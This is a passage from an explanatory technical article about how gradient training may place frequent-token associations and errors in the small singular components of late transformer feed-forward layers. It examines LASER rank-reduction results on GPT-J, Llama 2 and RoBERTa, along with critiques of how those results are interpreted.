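# How gradient training places errors and frequent patterns in later-layer transformer weights

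## Transformer weights, singular values and the question

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. What it has learned is stored in its weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps, by gradient descent, to make the tokens of real text more probable. Nobody decides what each matrix will store, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

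Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that deleting most of one weight matrix late in the network, the part with the small singular values, can make a language model answer more questions correctly. They called this procedure layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). When they kept only the part that LASER deletes, the model produced common words such as "the" or wrong answers of the right kind. They did not know why training leaves such content there. Stating that question precisely requires explaining how a transformer adds up its answer, what a singular value is, and what one step of training does to a matrix.

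### The transformer block

The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers. In GPT-J, the open model that Sharma and colleagues examined most closely, d is 4,096. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks (28 in GPT-J). Each block adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

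Each block makes two additions. Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. For the position at hand it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, comes second and handles each position separately. If x is the vector at one position after attention, the block's output there is

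x + U_out φ(U_in x)

U_in maps x to a longer vector, typically four times its length. φ is a simple nonlinear function that sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and U_out maps the result back to d numbers. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. A row of U_in determines which inputs activate it, and a column of U_out determines what it adds to the stream.

The unembedding follows the last block and is a matrix with one row wₖ for each token k in the vocabulary. The dot product zₖ = wₖ · x is the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

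The stream is a sum and a dot product is linear, so the logit of "the" is also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding and one from each attention and feed-forward layer. (Most models rescale the vector just before the unembedding, so the contributions share a scaling that depends on the whole sum.) One late feed-forward layer can therefore raise the logit of "the" above that of the right answer by adding a vector that points along the unembedding row of "the".

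Elhage and colleagues also examine the shortest route through this sum, which runs from a token's embedding directly to the unembedding. This route uses only the current token, so it can at best reproduce bigram statistics, which describe what token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A feed-forward layer can also use information from other tokens, but only what attention has already brought into its position.

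### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into a sum of very simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vᵢ are input directions and the uᵢ are output directions. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Each uᵢvᵢᵀ is an outer product, the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in uᵢ times the b-th number in vᵢ. This matrix has rank one, and its output always lies along uᵢ. Applying W to a vector means multiplying the vector's component along each vᵢ by σᵢ, scaling uᵢ by the result, and adding up the scaled uᵢ.

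A 2×2 case shows all of it. Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 3√5 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The input directions are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, the output directions u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. Multiplied out, the two pieces are

```
   W         σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ         σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ
[3  0]     [1.5  1.5]     [ 1.5  -1.5]
[4  5]  =  [4.5  4.5]  +  [-0.5   0.5]
```

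Keeping only the first piece gives a rank-one approximation of W. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem states that no matrix of rank at most r is closer to W than the sum of the r largest pieces. Distance here means the most that the difference between the two matrices can stretch an input of length one. For this sum, it equals the first singular value left off, which is 2.24 in the example. The same sum is also closest if distance is measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

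However, the Eckart–Young theorem is about approximating the matrix, and it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same. Suppose the two rows of W compute the logits of two tokens, A and B, and the input is (2, −1). The full matrix gives A a logit of 6 and B a logit of 3, but the rank-one approximation gives A 1.5 and B 4.5, so the top token changes from A to B. The discarded component had contributed +4.5 to A and −1.5 to B. Its singular value is only a third of the other, but this input extends three times as far along v₂ as along v₁, so the two components contribute equally to the size of the output. The theorem weights all input directions equally, while the vectors in a language model may lie much more along some directions than others, so a component with a small singular value can still have a large effect.

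Sharma and colleagues use "higher-order components" for the pieces with the *smaller* singular values, which come later in a list ordered from largest to smallest. The lower-order components are the strong pieces at the top. LASER picks one matrix, keeps a fraction ρ of its maximum rank and discards the higher-order components. At ρ = 0.01, a matrix of rank 4,096 keeps 40 pieces.

### What one step of training writes

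Consider first a single linear layer that produces the logits directly, z = Wx. Let y be the target: a vector with a 1 for the token that really came next and 0 everywhere else. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token:

L = −Σₖ yₖzₖ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Differentiating with respect to one logit gives pₖ − yₖ, the predicted probability minus the target. That logit is row k of W times x, so by the chain rule the gradient for row k is (pₖ − yₖ)x. Stacking the rows gives

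gradient = (p − y)xᵀ

and a gradient descent step with learning rate η adds η(y − p)xᵀ to W.

So the update is an outer product. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) uses the prompt "Madrid is located in" as a test case. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with predicted probabilities of 0.5 for "the", 0.3 for "Spain" and 0.2 for "a", and the text continues with "Spain". The step adds 0.7ηx to the row for "Spain" and subtracts 0.5ηx from the row for "the" and 0.2ηx from the row for "a". "Spain" then scores higher for x and for any input that overlaps with x. In this sense, a gradient step stores an association in the matrix as the product of a key, which is the input vector, and a value, which is the correction to the output.

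The same form holds deeper in the network. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derive it layer by layer in *Backward Lens*. For any weight matrix, the gradient from one token position is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal backpropagated to its output. A text of n tokens gives a sum of n such products, so the gradient has rank at most n. Leaving normalization aside, the error signal at the last block's U_out is a weighted sum of unembedding rows. A step therefore adds η Σₖ(yₖ − pₖ)wₖ to the layer's output direction. This adds the correct token's row and subtracts the rows of the tokens the model wrongly favoured, each scaled by its error. Residual connections also carry the same vector to every earlier block, where it is mixed with other terms.

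The rows of U_in, by contrast, are vectors in the layer's input space, and a gradient step adds copies of the layer's input vectors to them or subtracts copies from them. Katz and colleagues call the pair of effects "imprint and shift", because the step imprints the input on U_in and changes U_out so that the output shifts towards the target. Truncating U_in therefore affects the output words indirectly, by changing which neurons respond to which inputs, rather than by directly removing stored words.

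If one adds up all the steps, the trained matrix is

W = W₀ + Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ

with W₀ the random starting matrix, xₜ the training inputs and gₜ the error signals, scaled by the learning rate and with the sign flipped. Irie and colleagues (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, put the point in this form, and Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, build a new kind of layer on it. Given a new input q, the layer returns W₀q + Σₜ gₜ(xₜ · q), so every training example contributes in proportion to its overlap with q.

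This algebra is exact only for plain gradient descent, because practical optimizers transform the gradient before applying it. *When and How Does Muon Precondition* (2026) analyzes one such optimizer, Muon, which replaces the gradient matrix with its polar factor. This keeps the singular directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so it remains open how far results about singular values under plain gradient descent carry over.

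### The linear associative memory

The sum of outer products suggests a simplified model of a weight matrix, and much of the theory on this question uses it. Let eᵢ be the vector for input i and wⱼ the vector for output j. A linear associative memory is the single matrix

W = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ wⱼeᵢᵀ

where αᵢⱼ is the strength of the association from i to j. If the input vectors are at right angles to each other and have length one, and the output vectors likewise, the score wⱼᵀWeᵢ returns exactly αᵢⱼ. The idea is old: *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to Kohonen's correlation matrix memories of 1972. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, brought it to transformers. They point out that random vectors in d dimensions are close enough to right angles for the scheme to work, with overlaps on the order of 1/√d, or about 0.016 at GPT-J's width.

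Bietti and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with the input and output vectors held fixed, produces a matrix of this form plus a remnant of the random start. Averaged over the training data, the gradient is

Σₖ E[(p̂(k | i) − p(k | i)) wₖeᵢᵀ]

where p̂ is the model's probability for token k after input i, p is the true one, and E is the average over inputs. With near-orthogonal vectors the strengths stop moving when the two agree. Suppose "the" follows "in" a fifth of the time. A memory whose only key is "in" settles at a probability of one fifth for "the", and by its own standard it has made no mistake. The mistake appears only when a question such as the one about Madrid has a better answer, and finding that answer takes more of the context than the last word. Much of what the literature on LASER calls noise may be of this kind, correct statistics in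 the wrong place.

Bietti and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this model. A linear map sends the sum of two inputs to the sum of their outputs, so it cannot give "Madrid" and "located in" together an answer that neither points to alone. Real feed-forward layers can do this because they have φ between their two matrices. The associative memory is therefore a model of one matrix, not of a whole layer.

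### The open question and its parts

Sharma and colleagues end their paper by listing what they could not explain: why higher-order components accumulate noisy answers during training, how the model's architecture and other structural choices contribute, and why the effect is specific to later feed-forward layers.

The associative memory makes the first of these look harder. Suppose 100 inputs are each associated with their own correct answer and also with "the", all with strength 1, and all the vectors are orthogonal. The 100 associations with "the" share an output, so they merge into a single outer product. The resulting matrix has 99 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to √101, about 10, whose output direction is almost entirely "the". Naive storage therefore puts a shared, frequent token in the largest singular component, which LASER keeps. If trained models have it in the smallest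 components, the cause must be something this model leaves out, such as the strengths that training produces or the overlap between real input vectors.

Chen and colleagues give the most developed answer so far. They separate distributional associations, predictions that depend only on the last token, from in-context reasoning, which has to combine several tokens, and they argue that feed-forward layers pick up the former early in training. But their proof that a frequent token ends up in the smallest singular direction concerns a model with no feed-forward layer at all. Evidence for one part of the story does not automatically support the next, so it helps to state the parts separately:

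- Removing small singular components raises accuracy, and does so mainly in late feed-forward matrices.
- The removed components hold the errors. The alternative is that truncation helps for some other reason, for instance by weakening a layer that interferes as a whole.
- Training picks up frequent patterns before rarer or more complicated ones.
- Those patterns go into feed-forward layers and not into attention.
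- Inside a feed-forward matrix they occupy the directions with small singular values, against the naive arithmetic above.
- Something about depth concentrates them in the later blocks.
- Wrong answers of the right kind get there too. Asked for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, one of the items in the test set of Sharma and colleagues, a model that names some other language has not fallen back on a common filler word, and the frequency of "the" does nothing to explain its answer.

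## What happens when small singular components are removed from late layers

LASER changes a trained model in one place, without further training. The experiments are simple enough to repeat in a few hours. The results are more mixed than the headline gain suggests, and some of them are explained by how answers are scored.

### Choosing a matrix, a layer and a rank

A single LASER intervention has three settings: the type of matrix, its layer and the retained fraction ρ. Each transformer block has six candidate matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and two in the feed-forward layer (U_in and U_out).

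Sharma and colleagues chose the settings by trial, because no theory predicts which will work best. For the main results, they tried U_in and U_out in every layer, with retained fractions from 0.9 down to 0.01. They scored each variant on 20% of a dataset and reported the best variant's accuracy on the other 80%. The choice therefore requires labelled questions from the same dataset and has to be repeated for every dataset and model. In their December 2023 preprint, they wrote that LASER needs no additional parameters or data. In the ICLR 2024 version, they changed this to "minimal additional parameters and data", which is more accurate.

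Testing on the held-out 80% guards against choosing a cut that scored well by chance. It doesn't show that LASER improves the model in general, because a cut that helps with one kind of question may have no effect on another, or may make the answers worse.

### GPT-J on CounterFact

Most of the analysis uses GPT-J because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. The questions come from CounterFact, a dataset of about 20,000 facts from Wikidata, each phrased in several ways, for a total of 65,757 prompts. For example, the answer to the prompt "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" is "Dutch". Every answer is a single token for GPT-J, and a response counts as correct only if the model gives that token the highest probability.

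Sharma and colleagues first truncated each matrix in turn, removing between 10% and 99.75% of its components, and measured the loss on the correct answers. Even severe truncation of the attention matrices had little effect on the loss. Truncating the feed-forward matrices raised the loss in early layers but began to lower it at around layer 20 of 28, most clearly for U_in.

The best single cut was in U_in of the last block, at ρ = 0.01. It raised accuracy on the held-out prompts from 13.1% to 24.0%, or about 5,700 more correct answers. The loss fell from 5.78 to 5.05, which means the geometric mean probability of the right answer roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.6%. Even the improved model therefore assigns most right answers a very low probability.

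With ρ = 0.01, this cut leaves the matrix with rank 40. In both versions of the paper, the caption to the table of best settings describes a reduction "from 4096 to rank 4" and puts it at about 99%, but rank 4 would mean removing 99.9% of the components, so the 4 is most likely a slip. Rank 40 is still a severe reduction, because the matrix can then be written with about 820,000 numbers instead of 67 million, and the output of the feed-forward layer depends on only 40 numbers computed from its input vector.

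Accuracy rises steadily as more components are removed, then drops. Sharma and colleagues saw a dip when they removed 99.95% of the components, leaving two. They also report that a question answered correctly at one level of truncation stays correct at more severe levels. This can hold only until accuracy starts to drop, but within that range it is good evidence that the effect is systematic. If truncation merely disturbed the model, some correct answers would become wrong again as more components were removed.

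A search over several feed-forward layers at once, starting from the last layer and the smallest ρ, raised accuracy to 29.2%. Sharma and colleagues label this top-10 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most probable tokens. But the 29.2% presumably counts only first choices, because they report a gain of 5.2 points over the single-layer result of 24.0%, which counts only first choices.

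Answers also became more consistent. Among the questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, the share for which it got every phrasing right rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

Removing these components makes GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. On held-out text from the Pile, its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after truncation of U_in, and to 4.9 after truncation of U_out. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 4.8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 4.8 equally likely tokens. The two increases add about 0.04 and 0.02 to the average loss per token. The removed components therefore help predict ordinary text, as one would expect if they raise the scores of common words, which often come next. However, Sharma and colleagues do not break the increase down by token, and they write that they do not yet fully understand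 it. They suggest that rescaling the logits might repair it.

### Eight datasets and three models

Sharma and colleagues ran the same search on eight datasets with GPT-J, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and RoBERTa, an older 12-layer model that fills in masked words. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the best single intervention for six of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Form of answer | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
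|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | open | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| WikidataQA | open | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| HotPotQA | open | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | two labels | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| TruthfulQA | two labels | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | two labels | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

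Over all eight datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It stayed the same for RoBERTa on TruthfulQA and fell by a tenth of a point for GPT-J on HotPotQA, a set of questions that have longer answers and require combining several facts. A search over hundreds of variants will usually find one that doesn't lower accuracy, so gains of a point or less mean little, but the large gains need an explanation.

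Whether that explanation applies depends on the form of the answer. On the open datasets, the model generates text and is marked correct if the text contains the right answer. On the datasets with fixed labels, the model only has to give the right label more probability than the other labels, however unlikely all of them are. The word "the" is not one of the labels, so pushing it out of first place cannot by itself produce a gain on these datasets.

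GPT-J's result on gender is the clearest case of accuracy improving while loss worsens. The task is to read a short biography and choose "male" or "female". Truncation raised accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%, but loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20, so the typical probability of the right label fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%. The model gave the right label less probability but ranked it above the wrong one more often. Accuracy rose while loss worsened in six of the 24 combinations. An account of LASER that mentions only frequent words doesn't explain this pattern.

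The results on two of the datasets are more suspect. On Epistemic Reasoning, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa and GPT-J both score exactly 37.1% before truncation. On TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scores 56.2% before and after truncation, and Llama 2 scores 56.2% after it. Two different models rarely agree to a tenth of a percent unless both always choose the same label. If that happened here, Llama 2's gain on TruthfulQA comes from switching to the more common label for every question and has nothing to do with truthfulness.

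Sharma and colleagues also truncated a small transformer trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its solve rate rose from 50.67% to 53%, a gain small enough that it may be chance. If the gain is real, LASER can remove something other than common words, since this model doesn't output English words.

### The facts that truncation recovers are rare ones

For every CounterFact question, Sharma and colleagues retrieved all texts in the Pile that mention both the subject and the answer. The questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation tended to have few such texts, and the gain was largest for facts with fewer than 50 texts. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a sort of denoising that makes weakly learned facts accessible.

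The counts are rough because a text can mention both Danielle Darrieux and French without stating that French was her mother tongue. Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. If the model already gets more of the common facts right, fewer of them are left to correct.

Even so, if the truncated matrix is where the facts are stored, it is odd that the model recovered rare facts after truncation removed 99% of the matrix's components. In the linear associative memory, a barely trained pair has a small strength. Unless it shares its direction with other pairs, it ends up in a small singular component, which truncation should delete first.

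The most natural explanation is that the rare facts were never in that matrix. Forty numbers are few for carrying thousands of separate facts about people and places. More plausibly, earlier blocks had already written the right answer into the residual stream, and the last feed-forward layer at full rank added something larger on top. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know where a model stores its facts, but they mention that deleting the layer entirely can work better than leaving it intact, though worse than truncating it. This fits the idea that the answer is already present when the layer acts.

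### What the removed components produce on their own

To find out what LASER removes, Sharma and colleagues kept only the matrix's higher-order components, the ones with small singular values. They tested this version of GPT-J on the questions that the model had answered incorrectly at full rank but correctly after truncation.

At full rank, the model often answered these questions with "a", "the" or "of". With only the removed components, it gave either common words again or wrong answers of the right kind. For "The original language of Hussar Ballad is", the kept components gave "Russian" and the removed ones gave "Portuguese". For "Mike Holmgren plays in the position of", the kept components gave "Quarterback" and the removed ones gave "Goalkeeper", a position in the wrong sport. For "The headquarter of Morr Music is located in", the kept components gave "Berlin" and the removed ones gave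 "the".

They then added the larger components back step by step. The output shifted towards common words, and the model's answers became less similar in meaning to the true ones on average, even though the larger components on their own give the right answers. On these questions, the removed components alone give answers closer to the truth than the complete matrix does.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the matrix encode conflicting answers, and that a generic word comes out when they clash. This is at least arithmetically possible. Suppose the parts contribute the following logits:

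```
                right answer   wrong entity   "the"
kept part            3              0           2
removed part         0              3           2
both together        3              3           4
```

The kept part alone produces the right answer and the removed part alone the wrong entity. Together they produce "the", which was the second choice of both. (Contributions add up this neatly only if the truncated matrix is U_out. With U_in, the nonlinearity φ comes in between.)

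In this example the removed part doesn't favour "the" any more than the kept part does. So when a model stops answering "the" after truncation, the association with "the" may have been spread over the whole matrix rather than held in the small components, and "the" may have ranked first only because support was split among the specific answers. In the Morr Music example, by contrast, the removed part produces "the" by itself. Any theory of what training puts where depends heavily on how often each case occurs, but Sharma and colleagues give no counts. They call their observation about wrong answers of the right type anecdotal.

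The choice of questions also limits the experiment. It used only questions that LASER corrected. Because nothing else changed, removing the components must have turned the wrong answers into right ones. The experiment doesn't show what these components do for questions the model already answered correctly, and the rise in perplexity suggests that some of what they do is useful.

### Is "the" a wrong answer?

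Chen and colleagues, a separate group, found the same effect in other models. They truncated U_in in the last layer of the open model Pythia-1B to ρ = 0.0125 and prompted the model with "Madrid is located in". The probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300.

Part of that rise is automatic, because probabilities have to add up to one. If the probability that "the" and "a" lost were shared among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, each would rise by a factor of about 2.2. The probabilities of "southern" and "northern" roughly doubled, in line with this, but the probability of "Spain" nearly quadrupled, so in this case truncation did more than suppress common words.

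However, "the" is a good continuation of "Madrid is located in". When the full model kept generating, it produced "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong region. Chen and colleagues also point out that a better prompt makes LASER unnecessary here, since the full model predicts "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of".

On CounterFact, GPT-J gets only one token to answer, so it scores zero if it begins with "the", even if it would have reached the right name two words later. Some of its headline jump from 13.1% to 24.0% may therefore come from answering sooner, with no change in what the model can recall. Llama 2, which may generate up to ten tokens on the same dataset, gained only two points. But answering sooner can't explain all of GPT-J's gains, because it also gained 14 points on WikidataQA, where it could generate ten tokens.

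### Arithmetic problems

Chen and colleagues also tried LASER on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The model sees some worked examples, then writes out its own solution step by step. They truncated U_out to ρ = 0.02 in the 28th of 32 layers of Microsoft's small model Phi-3, and in the 27th of 32 layers of both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows percent accuracy before and after truncation, by number of worked examples.

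| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation with LASER raised all three models' scores with one or two examples in the prompt and lowered them with four or eight, the usual number for this test. The only large gain was Phi-3's ten points with one example, which brought it to 66.1%. Adding a second example instead of truncating helped Phi-3 more, bringing it to 72.2%. The Llama gains were about one point and were reported without error bars, so they are hard to distinguish from noise.

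Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation removes spurious distributional associations and so leaves more room for reasoning from the context. The pattern in the table is also consistent with LASER mostly helping the model give its answer in the right form. Extra examples also show the model that form, so LASER should then help when there are few examples and only reduce accuracy when there are many. The accuracies alone don't distinguish between these two explanations.

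### Faster searches and other decompositions

LASER tests every feed-forward matrix in the model, one at a time. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, replaced most of that search with a calculation on 100 examples. (Sharma is one of the co-authors, so this is not an independent replication.) They ask how the loss would change if one singular value changed slightly. Since W is the sum of the pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the answer is

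∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

where G is the ordinary gradient of the loss for that matrix. They compute this for the twenty smallest singular values of each matrix, add up the negative results, and test truncation only on the five matrices with the most negative sums.

On GPT-J this shortcut was about ten times faster than the full LASER search but clearly worse. The average gain over the eight datasets was 5.65 points, against 8.24 for the full search, and accuracy on the gender task was 81.0% instead of 97.5%. Sreeram and colleagues then split the matrix into blocks of consecutive rows and truncated each block separately, on the theory that different groups of rows carry different noise. When they also used only 100 examples to choose the final setting, the average gain was 9.19 points and the search was 52 times faster.

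The fast method's entire accuracy advantage over LASER comes from one dataset, Epistemic Reasoning, where it scores 62.2% and LASER scores 38.3%. On the other seven datasets, it is on average 2.3 points worse than LASER. The Epistemic Reasoning figures again look like the result of constant answers. GPT-J starts at 37.1% and stays at exactly that figure when Sreeram and colleagues truncate U_out or the attention matrices they tried. Their best result on this dataset, the source of their headline gain of 24.6 points, is 62.9%. Since 37.1% and 62.9% add up to 100%, it looks very much as if the untouched model always gives one label and the truncated model always gives the other.

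Their results do support one part of the original finding. On CounterFact, truncating U_in gave 23.2% accuracy, while truncating U_out, the query matrix or the key matrix left it between 13.0% and 13.3%. Their view of what LASER does has little to do with errors or facts. They argue that 100 examples are enough because adapting to a task mostly means picking up the style of its prompts and answers, which repeats across examples.

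To make models smaller, *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (Elichi and Jbilou, 2026) arranges weights in a three-dimensional array, applies a cosine transform along the third dimension and truncates the SVD of each resulting slice. A small component in this scheme no longer belongs to one weight matrix, so removing it doesn't directly show what training leaves in a single late layer.

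These tests used older models. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier. Sreeram and colleagues, writing in October 2025, used only GPT-J (2021) and RoBERTa (2019). Sreeram and colleagues list the restriction to small, English-only models as a limitation.

The gradient-based selection rule is backwards as written. A negative derivative means that *increasing* the singular value would lower the loss, so the component is useful, but Sreeram and colleagues treat negative values as a reason to remove it. The rule still tends to find matrices worth truncating, and in many cases it picks the same one as the full search. Perhaps it detects matrices whose smallest components matter a lot to the task, whether they help or hurt.

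Their figures give some support for this. For GPT-J on FEVER, a dataset of claims to label as true or false, they list the twenty most negative derivatives among the 4,096 singular values of one matrix. Ten of these belong to the twenty smallest singular values, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. On three other datasets the number is between 7 and 12. The matrices are in blocks 6 to 11, so the pattern is not limited to late layers. A small singular value can have a large derivative because G is a sum of outer products of error signals and inputs. The derivative is large when the inputs lie strongly along vᵢ and the errors along uᵢ, regardless of the size of σᵢ.

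## Whether the removed components store the errors

GPT-J improves without the small singular components and gives wrong answers with only those components. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the small components hold the errors and can override the better answer in the large ones. Their conclusion is plausible, but a model whose errors come from somewhere else could also produce both results.

The argument depends on what "store" means. A component can reasonably be said to store an error if training made it raise a wrong token above the right one for some input to the intact model. An improvement after removal shows only that the intact layer was doing some harm.

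### A layer that is too strong

Logits add up across layers, so it is easy to construct a case in which the last layer does harm without storing an error in its small components. Suppose the logits are as follows:

```
                             right answer   wrong entity   "the"
earlier layers                   4              5            3
last layer                       3              0            5
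sum, last layer at full size     7              5            8
sum, last layer at 40%           5.2            5            5
sum, last layer deleted          4              5            3
```

The model predicts "the" when the last layer's output is at full size, and the wrong entity when the layer is removed. It predicts the right answer only when the layer's output is scaled down to between a third and a half of its full size. Small and large components play no separate roles here, because the whole output is scaled evenly.

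Sharma and colleagues found that deleting the layer can work better than leaving it intact but doesn't work as well as truncating it. Scaling down the whole layer could produce the same ordering, so the result doesn't establish that the 40 components LASER keeps are useful and the other 4,056 are harmful.

Truncation probably shrinks the layer's output a lot. Sharma and colleagues calculated the effective rank of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices, a measure that equals r for a matrix with r equal singular values and is lower when a few values dominate. LASER's best cuts keep far fewer components than the effective rank, so the removed components, though individually weak, together make up much of the matrix.

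A change in the layer's output can also improve the loss without changing any answer. Because of the rescaling before the unembedding, removing a part that favours no particular token can scale all the logits up or down by the same factor. For example, if three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0 and the second is the right answer, its probability is 0.245. Halving all three logits raises this probability to 0.307 and lowers the loss from 1.41 to 1.18, although the ranking stays the same.

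GPT-J ranked the right answer first on only 13% of CounterFact prompts, so flatter probabilities could well lower its average loss. The LASER paper compares layers by loss, so some of the improvement in that comparison may come from flatter probabilities. The jump in accuracy can't come from rescaling all logits together, because that never changes which token ranks first.

### What the removed components do alone

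Running GPT-J with only the small components doesn't isolate their content, because the other 27 blocks and the last block's attention still contribute to the answer. In the example above, the model gives the wrong entity when the last layer outputs almost nothing, and that answer comes entirely from the earlier layers. To attribute a wrong answer to the small components, one would have to check that the model answers differently when the layer is removed entirely. Sharma and colleagues compare the accuracy of the truncated model with that of the model without the layer, but they don't compare answers question by question.

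Sharma and colleagues list twelve examples in the conference version of their paper. In half of them the small components produce a common word, and in the other half they produce a specific wrong answer. Some of the specific answers look like guesses from the wording of the prompt. For "Walter Zenga is a professional", the large components produced "Soccer" and the small ones "Photographer". For "Emmanuelle Devos's profession is a", they produced "Actor" and "Teacher". Someone who had never heard of either person might give the second answer, so the model may have lost access to the right fact without storing a false one about Zenga or Devos. "Pakistan" for the origin of Saeed Akhtar Mirza, who is from Mumbai, is harder to explain this way, because the answer seems to depend on the name. Twelve examples are too few to tell which kind is more common.

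There is a further problem when the altered matrix is U_in, because the nonlinearity φ comes after it. Write U_in as K + R, where K is the kept part and R the removed part. The layer computes U_out φ(Kx + Rx), which is generally different from U_out φ(Kx) + U_out φ(Rx). Here are three neurons, with a φ that sets negative numbers to zero:

```
Kx    Rx    intact neuron   K alone   R alone   effect of R in the intact neuron
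 3    -2         1             3         0                  -2
-3     2         0             0         2                   0
 2     1         3             2         1                   1
```

In the first row, R has no effect alone, but in the intact model it cancels two thirds of the neuron's activity. In the second row, R alone activates the neuron, but it has no effect in the intact model because K keeps the neuron off. Only the third row fits the storage argument. An answer the model gives with R alone may therefore come from neurons that are inactive in the intact model.

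All eight of the best cuts for GPT-J, and 20 of the 24 across the three models, are in U_in. The problem mostly disappears for U_out, because that matrix acts on the same neuron activations whether or not its small components are present. But in later experiments by Sreeram and colleagues, truncating U_out hardly changed GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, so the cleaner test has almost no effect to explain.

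### Other cuts and the search for the best one

Sharma and colleagues also tried magnitude pruning, which sets the individual weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. They pruned one layer at a time and tested on CounterFact. Pruning the later feed-forward layers raised accuracy by an amount they describe as similar to LASER's improvement. They left the connection between the two methods for future work.

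Magnitude pruning usually doesn't lower the rank of a matrix, so the gain doesn't depend on cutting along singular directions. Both methods may still remove much the same thing. A strong singular component affects many weights in a coordinated way, while the smallest weights, taken as their own matrix, may look more like noise with no dominant direction. Deleting these weights would then leave the largest components mostly intact and disturb the weaker ones. Comparing the singular components before and after pruning would show whether this happens. The row-block method of Sreeram and colleagues raises a related problem, because a component that is small within its block may not be small in the whole matrix.

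The search is another reason for caution, because the best of many candidates can look good by luck. For GPT-J, it covered two matrices in each of 28 layers at seven retained fractions, or 392 candidates. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because several of the published best settings for the other models use a fraction of 0.4, which isn't among the seven, and the search on CounterFact was finer. But luck can't explain the CounterFact result, because on the roughly 13,000 prompts used for choosing, even the luckiest of 392 useless cuts might look only a point or two better than the intact model.

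The search does affect the meaning of "error". The best cut for GPT-J is in the last block on CounterFact, in the 15th on the gender task and in the 8th on TruthfulQA. The search selected each cut because it raised the score on one set of questions. If that higher score is also the reason for saying that the removed components store errors, the claim is close to circular. The same components also helped predict ordinary text, since perplexity rose when they were removed.

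### Where an edit works and where a model stores a fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that successfully changing a layer is a poor guide to what the layer stores. The study also used GPT-J and CounterFact. The researchers selected 652 facts that the model completes correctly and located each one by causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the embedding of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then copies in internal vectors from an undisturbed run, a few layers at a time. The layers where this restores the answer are taken to carry the fact.

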